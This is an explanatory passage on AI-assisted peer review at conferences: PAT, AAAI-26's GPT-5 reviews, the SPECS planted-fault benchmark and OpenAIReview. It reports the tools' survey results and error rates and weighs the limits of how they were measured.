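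The figures also depend on who took part and who responded. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff describes the STOC trial as entirely optional, but this probably mattered little because authors had opted in with over 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. At ICML, there were 869 responses, about one for every five papers. An author whose proof PAT had helped fix may have been more willing to respond than one who had received many false alarms. Even if all 869 respondents had written theory papers, 35.4% of them would be 308 authors, or about 7% of the 4,500 papers. The share among papers whose authors did not respond is unknown.

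Neither trial had a comparison group. Authors reread their papers before a deadline anyway, and would have caught some of these errors without PAT.

Over 90% of the STOC respondents found the feedback helpful, although only 55.8% considered it mostly or fully factual. Authors can find partly inaccurate feedback helpful because one correct report of a broken proof can justify reading several wrong ones, and an author who knows the proof can often dismiss a wrong report quickly. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that the STOC authors filtered the feedback this way. An outside reviewer would need to do much more work to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

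Google has since changed PAT in response to complaints from ICML authors. In *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say that the NeurIPS 2026 version had better search, compared papers with related work, and analysed their strengths and weaknesses as well as individual errors. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues report that 54.4% of NeurIPS respondents saw "an improvement in performance", which could refer to the tool or to their papers. They also warn ICLR authors that PAT can miss flaws.

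A paper may become harder to judge if PAT fixes its obvious errors but misses a deeper one. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that such tools can make papers superficially stronger, so human reviewers must work harder to identify the good ones.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made AI reviews part of its official review process. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that AAAI's 2026 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The system generated all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper, using credits donated by OpenAI.

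The system used GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting:

1. Software converts the PDF to text with readable equations and tables, and the model receives both versions.
2. Five stages check the paper's story (its problem, contribution and supporting evidence), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage sees the results of the earlier ones. The model can run code to check calculations and experiments, and search the web for published work when it assesses significance.
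3. The model combines the findings into a draft, checks the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and writes the final review.

The reviews gave no scores or recommendations, which avoided GPT-5's known tendency to accept too many papers. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. GPT-5 and o3 accepted nearly two-thirds of them, and the other four models accepted almost all. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions.

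An AI review could still influence a decision, because senior committee members saw it when they chose which papers to reject in the first phase. Authors could reply only if their paper passed that phase, so a false report of a fatal flaw could count against a paper without the authors being able to answer it.

### How participants rated the AAAI reviews

Authors and committee members filled in 2,009 questionnaires about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows how much higher the average agreement was for AI reviews.

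| Statement about the review | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | 0.61 |
| It suggested useful improvements to the presentation | 0.54 |
| It suggested useful improvements to the research design | 0.49 |
| It was thorough | 0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 |
| It made technical errors | 0.22 |
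| Its suggestions were wrong or unhelpful | 0.11 |

Participants thought the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors, but also more likely to make errors of their own and to dwell on minor points.

The sizes of these differences are uncertain because a different mix of people rated each kind of review. Committee members filled in 71% of the questionnaires about AI reviews, but only 35% of those about human reviews. If committee members gave every review a 1 and authors gave every review a 0, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even with no difference in quality. Biswas and colleagues also compared the reviews within each group, and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The preference is therefore probably real, but the pooled differences may be too large or too small.

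Some of the "human" reviews may also have come partly from AI. Verma points out that the pilot does not address reviewers' own use of AI.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

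In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Nitpicking and excessive length were also common complaints. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped AI and human comments on ICLR and NeurIPS papers by topic. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about novelty and other concerns with the paper as a whole.

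In the first phase of reviewing for its 2027 conference, AAAI again supplements two reviews with an AI review that makes no recommendation.

### SPECS: planted faults for the AAAI system

The survey could not measure how many errors the system missed, so Biswas and colleagues also built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five stages. They used GPT-5.4 to plant 783 faults in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one fault per copy. An LLM judge then decided whether each review had explicitly identified the fault. The last column of the table shows how many faults, out of a random sample of 35, two people both considered worth raising in a review.

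| Type of fault | Faults | Found with one prompt | Found by the full system | Worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The full system found many more faults than a single prompt did, and the largest gain was on story faults, the type closest to framing flaws. Telling a model to examine a paper's story separately therefore seems to help. As with other planted errors, though, the model may have detected only a contradiction between the altered passage and the rest of the paper.

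The system also left out some faults it had found. Its significance stage identified 82 of the 154 significance faults, but the final reviews mentioned only 69, so they left out at least 13. Some omissions may have been sensible, because the two human checkers agreed that only three of the seven significance faults they examined were worth raising.

The same problem makes the overall score hard to interpret. Both checkers accepted only 63% of the 35 sampled faults, and they agreed that nine were too minor for a review. A reviewer that concentrated on serious problems would lose points for ignoring the minor ones. Biswas and colleagues do not give a separate score for the faults the checkers accepted. SPECS, like SPOT, also includes no sound papers.

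### Votes on individual comments

Nguyen and colleagues collected feedback on individual comments instead of whole reviews. They put online a review tool called OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and let anyone upload a paper and like or dislike each comment. Over 13 weeks, the tool produced 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers.

The system showed 27,587 comments, about 20 per review. Users voted on only 2.5% of them, liking 407 and disliking 283. The users were anonymous, so some may not have been the papers' authors.

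An LLM sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason:

| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial nitpick | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| Error in converting the paper to text | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

False positives and nitpicks together account for 56% of the dislikes. Votes are an imperfect measure of accuracy because more than a fifth of the disliked comments seemed to be correct (second row). Nguyen and colleagues found that some of these were minor, but an author might also dislike a comment because it threatens the paper.

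Users also marked 1,348 comments as resolved. They resolved 41% of the comments they disliked but only 24% of those they liked, and Nguyen and colleagues think some people used the resolve button to dismiss comments rather than to record that they had fixed a problem.

### Different users, different standards

How useful a comment is depends on what the reader has to do with it. PAT often found missing absolute value signs and inequalities pointing the wrong way. An author can correct these in minutes and will be glad to have caught them before submission. A committee member deciding whether to reject the paper has little use for them and has to read past them to find anything more important. This may be one reason authors at AAAI favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

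None of these deployments measured how many fundamental flaws the AI reviews missed. Authors answered the PAT surveys about what the tool had found, and users of OpenAIReview could vote only on comments it had made. The AAAI survey came closest because it had a question about whether the AI review had overlooked something, but an overlooked point could be anything from a missing reference to a false theorem.

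Randomised trials at other conferences can provide the comparison groups that these deployments lacked. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,920 ICML 2026 reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on LLM use, which allowed them to compare reviews of the same paper. NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that assigns reviewers to work without an LLM, with an LLM, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Researchers would still need an independent record of each paper's flaws to count the ones that reviewers missed.

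AAAI could assemble a partial record from the papers it has already handled. Its committees rejected many of the 22,977 papers, and some of the human reviews must describe fatal flaws. Experts could confirm a sample of those flaws and check whether the AI reviews mentioned them. The record would still omit flaws that the human reviewers missed. A similar study of PAT would need the authors' help, because Google's policy for the NeurIPS and ICLR programmes is to delete its copies of the papers and feedback within a week of each programme's end.
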